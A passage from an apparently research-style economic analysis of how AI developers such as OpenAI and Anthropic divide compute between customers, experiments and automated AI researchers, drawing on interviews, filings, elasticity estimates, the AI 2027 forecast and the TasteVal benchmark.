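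Patel objected that even diminishing returns could be very valuable if AI systems were as capable as Amodei expects. Knowing that returns are logarithmic doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the best split depends on how high the value of another dollar was to begin with as well as how quickly it falls, and logarithmic returns describe only how quickly it falls.

Amodei also distinguished the share a company wants from the share it gets. A company must order data centres long before it knows how many customers it will have, and demand then determines how much compute is left for research. In Amodei's example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, and every $50 billion spent on inference supports $150 billion of revenue. The middle row of the table below is Amodei's, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

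| Compute that customers use | Compute left for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion loss |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion profit |
| $60 billion | $40 billion | $180 billion | $80 billion profit |

The company makes a profit when the share of its compute used for research is smaller than its gross margin, which is 67% here. Compute for customers costs 33 cents per dollar of revenue, so revenue covers the whole compute bill only if customers use at least 33% of the compute. This calculation leaves out staff and other expenses, but it helps explain the companies' results. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder. That was well below research's share of its compute, and the company made a large loss. Anthropic's margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026,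 so it could use at least 73% of its compute for purposes other than paying customers and still have revenue well above its compute bill.

Amodei told Patel that a company that had bought too much compute could go bankrupt if it was wrong by a single year about when demand would arrive. The risk is real. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute for years, but its customers can leave at any time. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei gave this danger as the reason for buying compute more cautiously than some rivals. He also had a reason to present research spending as disciplined, since Anthropic had told investors that it expected to become profitable in 2028.

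### Outside finance and competition

A company that can raise money from investors doesn't need customers to pay for this year's experiments, which is how MiniMax and Z.ai could spend several times their revenue on research compute. Epoch AI observes in its analysis of GPT-5 that investors often accept years of losses from a fast-growing company. Uber, for example, lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, though its commitments for later years are far larger.

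Outside finance also gives a developer reasons to serve customers who bring in little profit. Growing sales suggest to investors that the next model will sell too, so a customer may be worth more than the margin on their subscription. But a good model can also attract investors before it has earned back its cost. Cheap capital therefore encourages spending on whatever investors believe will produce later profits, whether that is research or serving customers. When capital becomes expensive, experiments that might make money in five years lose value faster than customers who pay today.

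Competition can raise research spending while making it less profitable. A developer with a better model gains new customers and takes others from its rivals, so research can be worth more to one company than to the industry as a whole. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not automate AI research. A company that believes this will keep funding research even when the next model is unlikely to repay its cost, because it expects to lose existing sales otherwise.

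Competition also gives a developer less time to earn back what it spends on research. Epoch AI says Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, and compares leading models to infrastructure that quickly loses value. Competitors can copy methods too, which reduces the reward for discovering them. If these effects were strong enough, a developer might do better to do less research, follow the leaders and sell a cheaper model.

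Amodei expects three or four companies to remain, because entering the market costs so much, and expects their models to differ enough for all of them to earn a profit. In a market like that, each company considers what the others are likely to spend when it chooses its research budget. Hao and Merrill's model has only one company, so it cannot show what budgets would result. They suggest adding competition as future work.

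## How automated research would change the use of research compute

Automated researchers need compute both to think and to test their ideas, so a developer that uses them has to divide its chips between thinking and experiments. With human researchers, the developer pays for the thinking through salaries.

Better automated researchers could lead a developer to shift research compute either toward experiments or toward running the researchers. If nothing can replace experiments, the researchers will produce more ideas than the developer can test, so the developer should move chips to experiments. If careful thinking can replace many experiments, more chips should go to running the researchers. The first attempt to measure how well thinking can replace experiments gave contradictory results. OpenAI has barely faced this choice so far, because running research agents probably took only a few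 percent of its research compute in August 2026.

### The best division of a fixed budget

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. One with a constant elasticity of substitution suits this question:

Y = (a(A·I)^ρ + (1−a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, I is the compute that runs AI researchers, and E is experiment compute. A is the research labour that each unit of compute provides, so A·I is the total research labour. A rises when AI systems become better at research or need less compute to run. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily labour and experiments replace each other. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

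Suppose the developer has a fixed amount of compute for both uses. At the best division, the last unit of compute adds the same output in either use:

a × A^ρ × I^(ρ−1) = (1−a) × E^(ρ−1)

Collecting E and I on one side gives (E/I)^(1−ρ) = ((1−a)/a) × A^(−ρ). Raising both sides to the power σ, and using the fact that ρσ = σ − 1, gives

E/I = ((1−a)/a)^σ × A^(1−σ)

When A rises, the ratio of experiment compute to compute for researchers rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. The table shows the best division for a = 0.5 when A is 1, 10 and 100, and how much research output grows on the same chips.

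| σ | Experiments' share, A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 | Growth in output, A = 10 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 76% | 91% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 5.5 times | About 50 times |

With σ = 0.5 and A = 10, the developer moves about half of the researchers' chips to experiments. It still has almost five times as much research labour as before, because each remaining chip provides ten times as much. But experiments now limit progress, and even unlimited research labour could raise output only fourfold. With σ = 2, labour substitutes for experiments so well that the developer runs few of them, and output can grow without limit.

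AI systems may also become better at choosing experiments, so that each unit of experiment compute yields more information. If B measures this improvement, the term A^(1−σ) in the formula becomes (A/B)^(1−σ). The best division therefore depends on whether A or B grows faster. If both rise tenfold, it does not change, whatever the value of σ.

The formula omits final training runs and synthetic data, and it assumes that σ stays constant however abundant research labour becomes. More detailed models have not settled how compute would be divided either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves the allocation of compute among its roles to future work.

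A developer's spending would be useful evidence of how much each input adds to research output. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals its effect on output. For example, if running AI researchers took 24% of spending, 1% more of them would raise output by 0.24%. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes to inference.

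### Estimating the elasticity from past spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how developers responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. They assumed that AI systems did no research in those years, so the labour in their data is human. To apply the result to automated research, they also assumed that a future AI system could replace human researchers perfectly.

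If companies choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute, the production function implies

ln(experiment compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

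In their second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, rather than raw operations, because such experiments take more compute as models grow. They calculated this number by dividing experiment compute by training compute. They allowed for researchers extrapolating from smaller experiments, but assumed that researchers' skill at this stays the same.

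In this version, σ was estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper over the period, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The two estimates imply opposite changes in experiments' share. In the example with a = 0.5, a tenfold rise in A would reduce that share to about 2.5% if σ is 2.58 and raise it to 91% if σ is zero.

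Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Variation | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

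They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. That estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could be above or below 1. The same is true of the estimate for 2020 onwards, which has a standard error of 0.67. The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is therefore much less secure than the main estimate suggests.

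The near-frontier estimate is more stable but has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. The regression is meant to estimate how companies changed that number when prices changed, but the data contain no such changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

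Later estimates of OpenAI's budget suggest that one-third is far too low, since in 2024 everything outside final training runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. This error would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time; otherwise it would change only the constant in the equation. The true ratio probably did vary a great deal as companies moved from small projects to very large training runs.

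The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Wages, compute prices and model sizes all followed strong trends, so their effects are hard to separate with 27 observations. Even a good estimate would come from a period when the number of human researchers grew by familiar amounts, and σ could differ if AI systems multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

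Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest that developers run experiments on themselves. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would cost even less. If doubling either input alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, σ would be low.

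### The AI 2027 forecast

A forecaster who wants percentages has to assume an answer to this question. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) does so for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast divides all of one leading developer's compute, including compute for customers.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
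| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customer inference | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean's summary puts the share of compute for running AI researchers at 5% to 10%. The share stays this low because Dean expects that a larger one would leave plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments, which amounts to assuming that σ is below 1. During 2027, the ratio of experiment compute to compute for running AI researchers rises from 2.3 to 5.8. That rise would fit a σ of about 0.8 if research labour per unit of compute rose a hundredfold over the same period.

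Even 6% provides a lot of research labour. By late 2027, the developer in Dean's scenario has the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips and runs 600,000 copies of its AI researcher. Experiments get about 5.3 million H100 equivalents, or roughly nine per copy. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and assumes that it had 1,000 employees, which is ten H100s per employee. Each copy would therefore have about as much experiment compute as an OpenAI employee had in 2024. But Dean expects the copies to think about 20 times as fast as humans on average in 2027, so they would have far less experiment compute for the same amount of thinking.

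The forecast also assumes that the developer does no large pre-training runs in 2027 and instead keeps improving a large model from the year before, which frees compute for experiments and synthetic data. It assumes, too, that the developer's AI systems progress from superhuman programmers to superintelligence within the year. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", unlike the parts about chip production.

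The forecast's starting point also looks doubtful. Epoch AI's estimates imply that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, whereas Dean puts training runs at 40%. They also imply that about two-thirds went to experiments, synthetic data and other research outside the final runs, compared with 25% for Dean's equivalent categories. Part of the gap may come from large exploratory runs, if Dean counts them as training. But if experiments already took more than a third of compute in 2024, reaching 35% in 2027 would not be an increase. The forecast's reasoning about the small share of compute needed to run automated researchers is more useful than its apparent ninefold rise in experiments.

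*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the group behind AI 2027, forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A major reason is that the group now expects AI systems to speed up research less before they can do all of the coding. On this timetable, the split that Dean projected for late 2027 would arrive in the early 2030s, if it arrives at all. By then the developer would have had several more years of growth in chips and customers, so Dean's percentages might no longer be the best guess.

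### What research agents used at OpenAI in 2026

AI systems already use a measurable amount of compute for research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked.

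OpenAI did not say what share of research compute this represents, but a rough estimate is possible. If, as the two published figures indicate, a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. The true average is probably much higher, because people between those points use more than $600 and the heaviest users may use far more than $7,000. If use follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern when a few people use far more than the rest, the average is about $3,800 a day.

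The calculation also needs a headcount and a budget, neither of which OpenAI gives. The table assumes 2,000 people working 250 days a year and a research compute budget of $25 billion, half of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's total compute commitments in 2026. The table's last row assumes that tokens cost OpenAI half what a customer would pay for them.

| | Minimum average | Lognormal average |
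|---|---|---|
| Use per person per day | $940 | $3,800 |
| Use per year at customer prices | $0.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Share of research compute at customer prices | 2% | 8% |
| Share if the compute costs half as much | 1% | 4% |

The result is a few percent, which would double with 4,000 people and halve with 1,000. The published figures also leave out some use of agents. Dean forecast that 4% of all compute in 2026, or about 6% of research compute, would go to running AI researchers. That part of the forecast was close to what happened, although the figures for training and experiments are doubtful.

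In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If the share was 4% in July, it had been 0.04% in January. The share can't keep growing at this rate for long, because 4% can grow at most 25-fold before it reaches 100%.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, reaching a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown too. So far, agents appear to have added to the demand for experiments rather than replaced them, but the figures do not show how much of the increase came from agents and how much from having more chips. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit on progress as other bottlenecks shrink, as would happen if σ were below 1.

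These figures come from a company where people still direct the research. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of their output was high-level planning. Full automation could therefore require much more inference per project. Suppose a fully automated developer started with 5% of this compute on running researchers and 95% on experiments. If A then rose tenfold, experiments' share would rise to 98% with σ = 0.5, stay at 95% with σ = 1, and fall to 66% with σ = 2. Supervising agents also takes compute. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

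### How well AI systems choose experiments

Agents could reduce the need for experiment compute by choosing experiments better than people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each AI system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same across all tests, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

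Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, so it could match their results in about 43% of the chip time. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Choosing experiments better raises B in the formula, which makes the shift smaller in both cases. If A rose tenfold and B stayed the same, experiments' share would go from 50% to 76% with σ = 0.5, or to 9% with σ = 2. If B also rose by a factor of 2.3, the share would go to 68% or 19% instead.

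TasteVal's costs also show how much the division of compute depends on the size of the experiments. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time at $2.50 an hour. Forty hours on one chip cost $100, so at least $182, or 65%, went to running the AI systems. At OpenAI, the equivalent share is a few percent. If an AI researcher did the same amount of thinking to plan experiments on 1,000 chips for 40 hours, the experiments would cost $100,000 and the thinking would be about 0.2% of the total. It would presumably think harder before using 1,000 chips, but the cost of its thinking need not rise in proportion to the cost of the experiments.

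Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then predicted results more often, set conditions for stopping experiments early, and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, while the total cost of an attempt rose by 53%.

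The reported costs imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt. A 1.38-fold gain in efficiency saves about 28% of the experiment compute, or $28 when the chip time costs $100. The extra thinking would save money overall once the experiments cost more than about $500, and frontier developers run many experiments far larger than that. This suggests that labour can replace some experiment compute, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain.

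An AI researcher that could predict an experiment's result would not have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks and asked them to predict the scores. They compared the models' error with the error from simply guessing the previous score and with the lowest error that random variation allows. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

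Frontier research is harder than these tasks in several ways. TasteVal's tasks have quick and reliable scores, whereas researchers often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They found no wholly new methods among 540 solutions that AI systems submitted. The tasks also measure time saved on a single chip. A model that finishes in half the time on one chip would not necessarily achieve the same result with half as many chips in a large cluster, where many experiments run at once.

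The growth rates of A and B can be roughly compared because Jaffe and Sherburn use the same combined score for a model's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Cunningham and colleagues. Since December 2025, each additional point on the index has coincided with about 15% more efficient use of experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one point makes each unit of inference compute worth about 15% to 30% more as research labour. At the low end, A and B rise together and the best division stays the same. At the high end, A rises about 4.4 times as much as B over ten points, and with σ = 0.5 experiments' share would rise from 50% to 68%. Falling costs of running a model with a given ability would raise A further, so these figures probably understate the shift.

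The split also affects whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%, and that the recent effect of AI on research is about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn added the gain from better experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, the total effect is an average of the gains in labour and in experiments, weighted by what the developer spends on each. They found that this total exceeds the 15% threshold for almost any split if a point raises the value of research labour by more than about 21%. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, however, the total would exceed the threshold only if the gain in labour was in the upper half of the estimated range and experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

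## What developers have done when compute ran short

When compute runs short, a developer has to turn customers away, slow its research or buy more chips. Its choice is evidence of which use of compute it values most. OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly limited what customers could use and bought more capacity, but OpenAI has also taken chips from research to support a popular product. Most accounts of these episodes come from the companies themselves, and they rarely include the number of chips involved.

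### OpenAI's product launches

In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and far more people used it than the company had expected. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI would delay the feature for free users and temporarily limit how many images people could make. Later that year, he told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also borrowed capacity from research and slowed work on other features to meet the demand. He did not say how many chips researchers lost or for how long.

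OpenAI ran short again after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman posted an order of priorities for the next couple of months:

1. More total usage for paying ChatGPT users than they had before GPT-5.
2. API demand, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised.
3. A better free version of ChatGPT.
4. New API demand.

OpenAI ranked free users ahead of new API customers, who would have paid, so it was not simply maximising that month's revenue. Altman expected OpenAI's compute to roughly double within five months. The list ranks customers only against each other and leaves out research. Chen and Pachocki's regular ranking of research projects doesn't show how OpenAI divides compute between research and customers either, because it covers only the compute that research has already received.

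In November 2025, an OpenAI spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). He added that every dollar of infrastructure investment went to serving ChatGPT's users. Research used roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year, so the claim can't be literally true of compute, but it shows which use the company preferred to emphasise in public.

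OpenAI's main response was to buy more compute. Smith reports that it was spending almost $100 billion on backup data-centre capacity for unforeseen demand from both products and research. Altman argued that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that having too little would do more damage. Backup capacity can help OpenAI avoid choosing between researchers and customers if demand surges, but OpenAI has to pay for it even if no surge comes.

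OpenAI also shut down its compute-heavy video app Sora in 2026, only months after launching it. Smith had reported that the app might be costing millions of dollars a day. Each $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 2% of the $16.6 billion in payments to Microsoft that OpenAI recorded in 2025 under research, cost of revenue and marketing. The closure alone does not show whether researchers or other customers got the chips, so it is better evidence that OpenAI considered Sora a poor use of compute than that it put research ahead of customers.

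### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic has limited customers for longer. In July 2025, it announced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers that would start in late August. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and said some people were running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock.

Demand then grew much faster than Anthropic's compute. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, a fivefold rise in five months. If compute spending grew fourfold a year, as You estimates, it would have risen only about 1.8-fold over those five months. Anthropic therefore had to earn almost three times as much from each dollar of compute, move compute to serving customers, or leave some demand unmet.

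Amodei had chosen to buy compute cautiously. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". A company that follows this policy risks running short whenever sales exceed its forecast.

Anthropic then bought capacity wherever it could, including from SpaceX, a competitor. Forlini reports that the two companies made a series of deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic's other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs", which would make its next shortage worse. It has begun leasing data centres that its partners will build and manage, partly to depend less on those suppliers.

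In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, and it made an operating loss. Paying this higher price suggests that Anthropic expected even the least valuable use of its chips to be worth at least that much, since otherwise it should have taken chips from its least valuable experiments or customers instead. The argument is weaker if Anthropic signed the short-term contracts before it knew how many customers it would have.

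### Gan's inference about Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's registration statement offers more direct evidence. In a passage quoted by Gan, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one chip can replace another. It divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab" whose strategy prioritises frontier research.

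Gan infers from these statements that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers. If customers are waiting to buy more and Anthropic can move chips to them, it gives up a sale with every chip it keeps in research, and it would do that only if it expected the research to be worth more. That worth includes the benefit of staying ahead of rivals, so the research doesn't have to bring in as much revenue as the lost sale.

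The forgone sales could be large, because each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 supported almost $7 of sales. If it did turn down sales on those terms, it valued research very highly.

But a subscriber who reaches a weekly limit has already paid a fixed monthly fee, so giving that person more compute earns Anthropic no immediate revenue. It may stop them from cancelling or persuade them to buy a more expensive plan, but the value of that is much harder to measure. Usage limits on subscriptions are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic gives up sales for research. Limits on businesses that pay by the token would be much stronger evidence.

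Even for tokens, selling more may add little revenue once demand at current prices is met. Gan cites short-run estimates that the price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the number sold by slightly more than 1%. With an elasticity of 1.1, a developer would have to cut its price by about 8% to sell 10% more tokens, and revenue would rise by less than 1%. The gain would be larger if the price cut also attracted customers from rivals, or if customers responded more over time. A developer facing such demand could keep chips in research even if it didn't value research unusually highly.

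"Demand" is also ambiguous, because the statement that demand exceeded capacity could cover Anthropic's researchers as well as its customers. Researchers there, too, want more compute than they get. Even a company that divided its chips perfectly would leave both groups wanting more.

### Other explanations for the shortage

Anthropic had to order compute well before it knew that revenue would grow fivefold in five months. A forecasting error could therefore explain why it ran short, but not why it limited customers rather than research. If Anthropic could move chips freely and put customers first, unexpected demand should have increased the customers' share of compute. Instead, the maximum share for paying customers fell from 38% in 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026. This supports Gan's reading, although not all of the remaining compute went to research.

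Anthropic may not have been able to move all its chips to serving customers. Gan notes a warning in the same filing that, if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that no longer suits those needs well. A cluster built for training might be one example. The warning is about what could happen, so it does not show that Anthropic had unsuitable chips in 2026. Still, it gives investors reason not to read "fungible" as meaning that every chip is equally good at every job. Anthropic gives up less revenue by keeping a chip in research if that chip would be less useful to customers.

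Daily peaks in demand can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, and customers want 60 of them for eight hours a day and 20 for the other sixteen. If the developer lets customers use at most 40, they will use an average of 27 over the day and research will get the other 73. Customers will run into limits every day, but an extra chip set aside for them would be busy only a third of the time. The developer could lend that chip to research at night, as DeepSeek does with its servers, but a long training run can't easily stop for eight hours a day. A developer can therefore use many of its chips for research while customers run into limits, even if an hour of research on a chip is worth less than an hour of serving customers at the peak.

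Some limits on customer access are due to safety work rather than a shortage of chips. Gan reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic has sometimes postponed a launch or offered a new model to only some customers at first, to give its safety work time to catch up. Sales lost for this reason are weak evidence of the value of research compute.

The shortage may also have eased by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% that quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards and attributes partly to its models being weaker than competitors'. If that is right, more compute for customers would not have fixed the weakness in its models, but research might have.

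Anthropic probably protected its research compute during the first half of 2026. The evidence does not establish that it valued the last research chip at several times its cost, because nobody outside the company knows how much the customers whose usage it limited would have paid.

### OpenAI's December 2026 memo

OpenAI's most recent instructions to staff put more weight on customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, sent a memo on 3 December 2026 that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure, in place of its number of users. He told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan about six months ahead rather than two years. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relates that Bloomberg saw the memo and reported on it the next day.

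Brockman said that the greater the efficiency, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes", according to *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). He did not say that the savings would go to experiments.

Time-discounted revenue gives future sales less weight the later they come. At an illustrative discount rate of 30% a year, $100 of sales in six months counts as $88 today, and $100 in two years counts as $59. Research that pays off in two years would therefore have to produce about 1.5 times as much revenue as a six-month project to rank equally. Long-term research can still qualify under this measure, but an uncertain experiment needs a larger potential payoff.

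The memo exempts the most important research from much of this pressure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would invest most consistently in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier, because he expected them to be the main basis of revenue for the next two years. OpenAI will also continue some long-term projects, such as developing drugs with AI. Research with no clear connection to the reasoning models or these projects is less protected.

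Free users may stand to lose even more when compute runs short. 凤凰网科技 reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, 100 million of them paying subscribers. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that takes another step to turn into revenue. But OpenAI still plans to increase the number of weekly users, and its growing advertising business lets it earn money from people who don't subscribe.

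A shortage of revenue seems to have prompted the memo more than a shortage of chips did. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. If OpenAI had prepared enough compute to meet that target, it may have had capacity to spare. Constantin adds that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. That gives OpenAI less freedom to pay for research with investors' money.

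The planned share listing adds to the pressure. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users*, recalls that Altman had postponed the listing so that OpenAI could deal with AI safety concerns as a private company, free to make decisions that might not suit shareholders. In his memo, Brockman tells staff to accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist those that interfere with the company's mission. The memo does not report any transfer of chips from research to customers, so it is evidence only of OpenAI's intentions.

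### How priorities depend on time

Research appears to be the easiest use of compute to interrupt briefly. A developer can pause experiments for a few days and resume them later, whereas customers who can't use a product may switch to a competitor at once. A developer can therefore borrow research chips for an image launch and still give research most of its compute over the year. Borrowing does more harm the longer it lasts, because delayed experiments eventually delay the next model.

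During longer shortages, both companies asked some customers to use less while they waited for new capacity. The customers who lost most were usually those who brought in little additional revenue, such as free users and heavy users on fixed-price plans. Google has gone further by giving DeepMind's research and model development priority for compute and accepting lower Cloud revenue in the short term.

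The public record probably understates how often developers take compute from research. Millions of customers can notice and complain about a new usage limit, but outsiders usually learn that a research team has lost its chips only if an executive mentions it. Altman's remark about the image launch may describe a common practice or a rare exception.

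## Whether customer demand would crowd out experiments by automated researchers

In past shortages, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly limited customers and protected research. Automated researchers could strain that arrangement, because a model that can run AI experiments can also do a great deal of work that customers would pay for. Customers might then take the compute that the automated researchers need for their experiments. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

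1. A developer's total compute is fixed in the short run.
2. Better models raise customer demand faster than the supply of compute grows.
3. The developer serves that demand before it supplies its own experiments.
4. Research slows substantially when it loses the compute.

Customer demand could well exceed a developer's compute for months at a time, but it is much less clear that the developer would put customers first. Even if it did, cutting research's share of compute from 73% to 50% would slow research by only about 17% under a plausible assumption. A fast-growing developer can also give research more chips each month even as research's share of them falls.

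### Whether total compute is fixed

A developer orders compute long before using it. Amodei told Patel that if demand then exceeds the forecast, "research gets squeezed" and the company becomes more profitable. That is reasonably accurate over a few months, but the extra profit can pay for more research compute later.

In another interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described how strong this effect has become. OpenAI once lost money serving GPT-4, but a leading developer can now spend $10 on inference capacity, earn $50 in revenue and put the profit into training. The table extends this calculation to other costs of serving customers. It leaves out staff and all other expenses, so the amounts for research are upper limits.

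| Case | Cost of serving $1 of sales | Research compute that $10 of serving could pay for | Customers' share of compute at which sales cover the whole compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $0.67 | $5 | 67% |
| Amodei's example | $0.33 | $20 | 33% |
| Dylan Patel's example | $0.20 | $40 | 20% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.15 | $57 | 15% |

Revenue from customers can therefore increase the compute available for research even if research gets a smaller share of the total. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 73 for research. If sales pay for another 100 units and the developer then uses half of the total for research, research's share falls to 50%, but its compute rises from 73 units to 100.

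Expected sales also let a developer borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's chips, which a separate company will own and lease to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so they were relying more on future customers than on existing ones.

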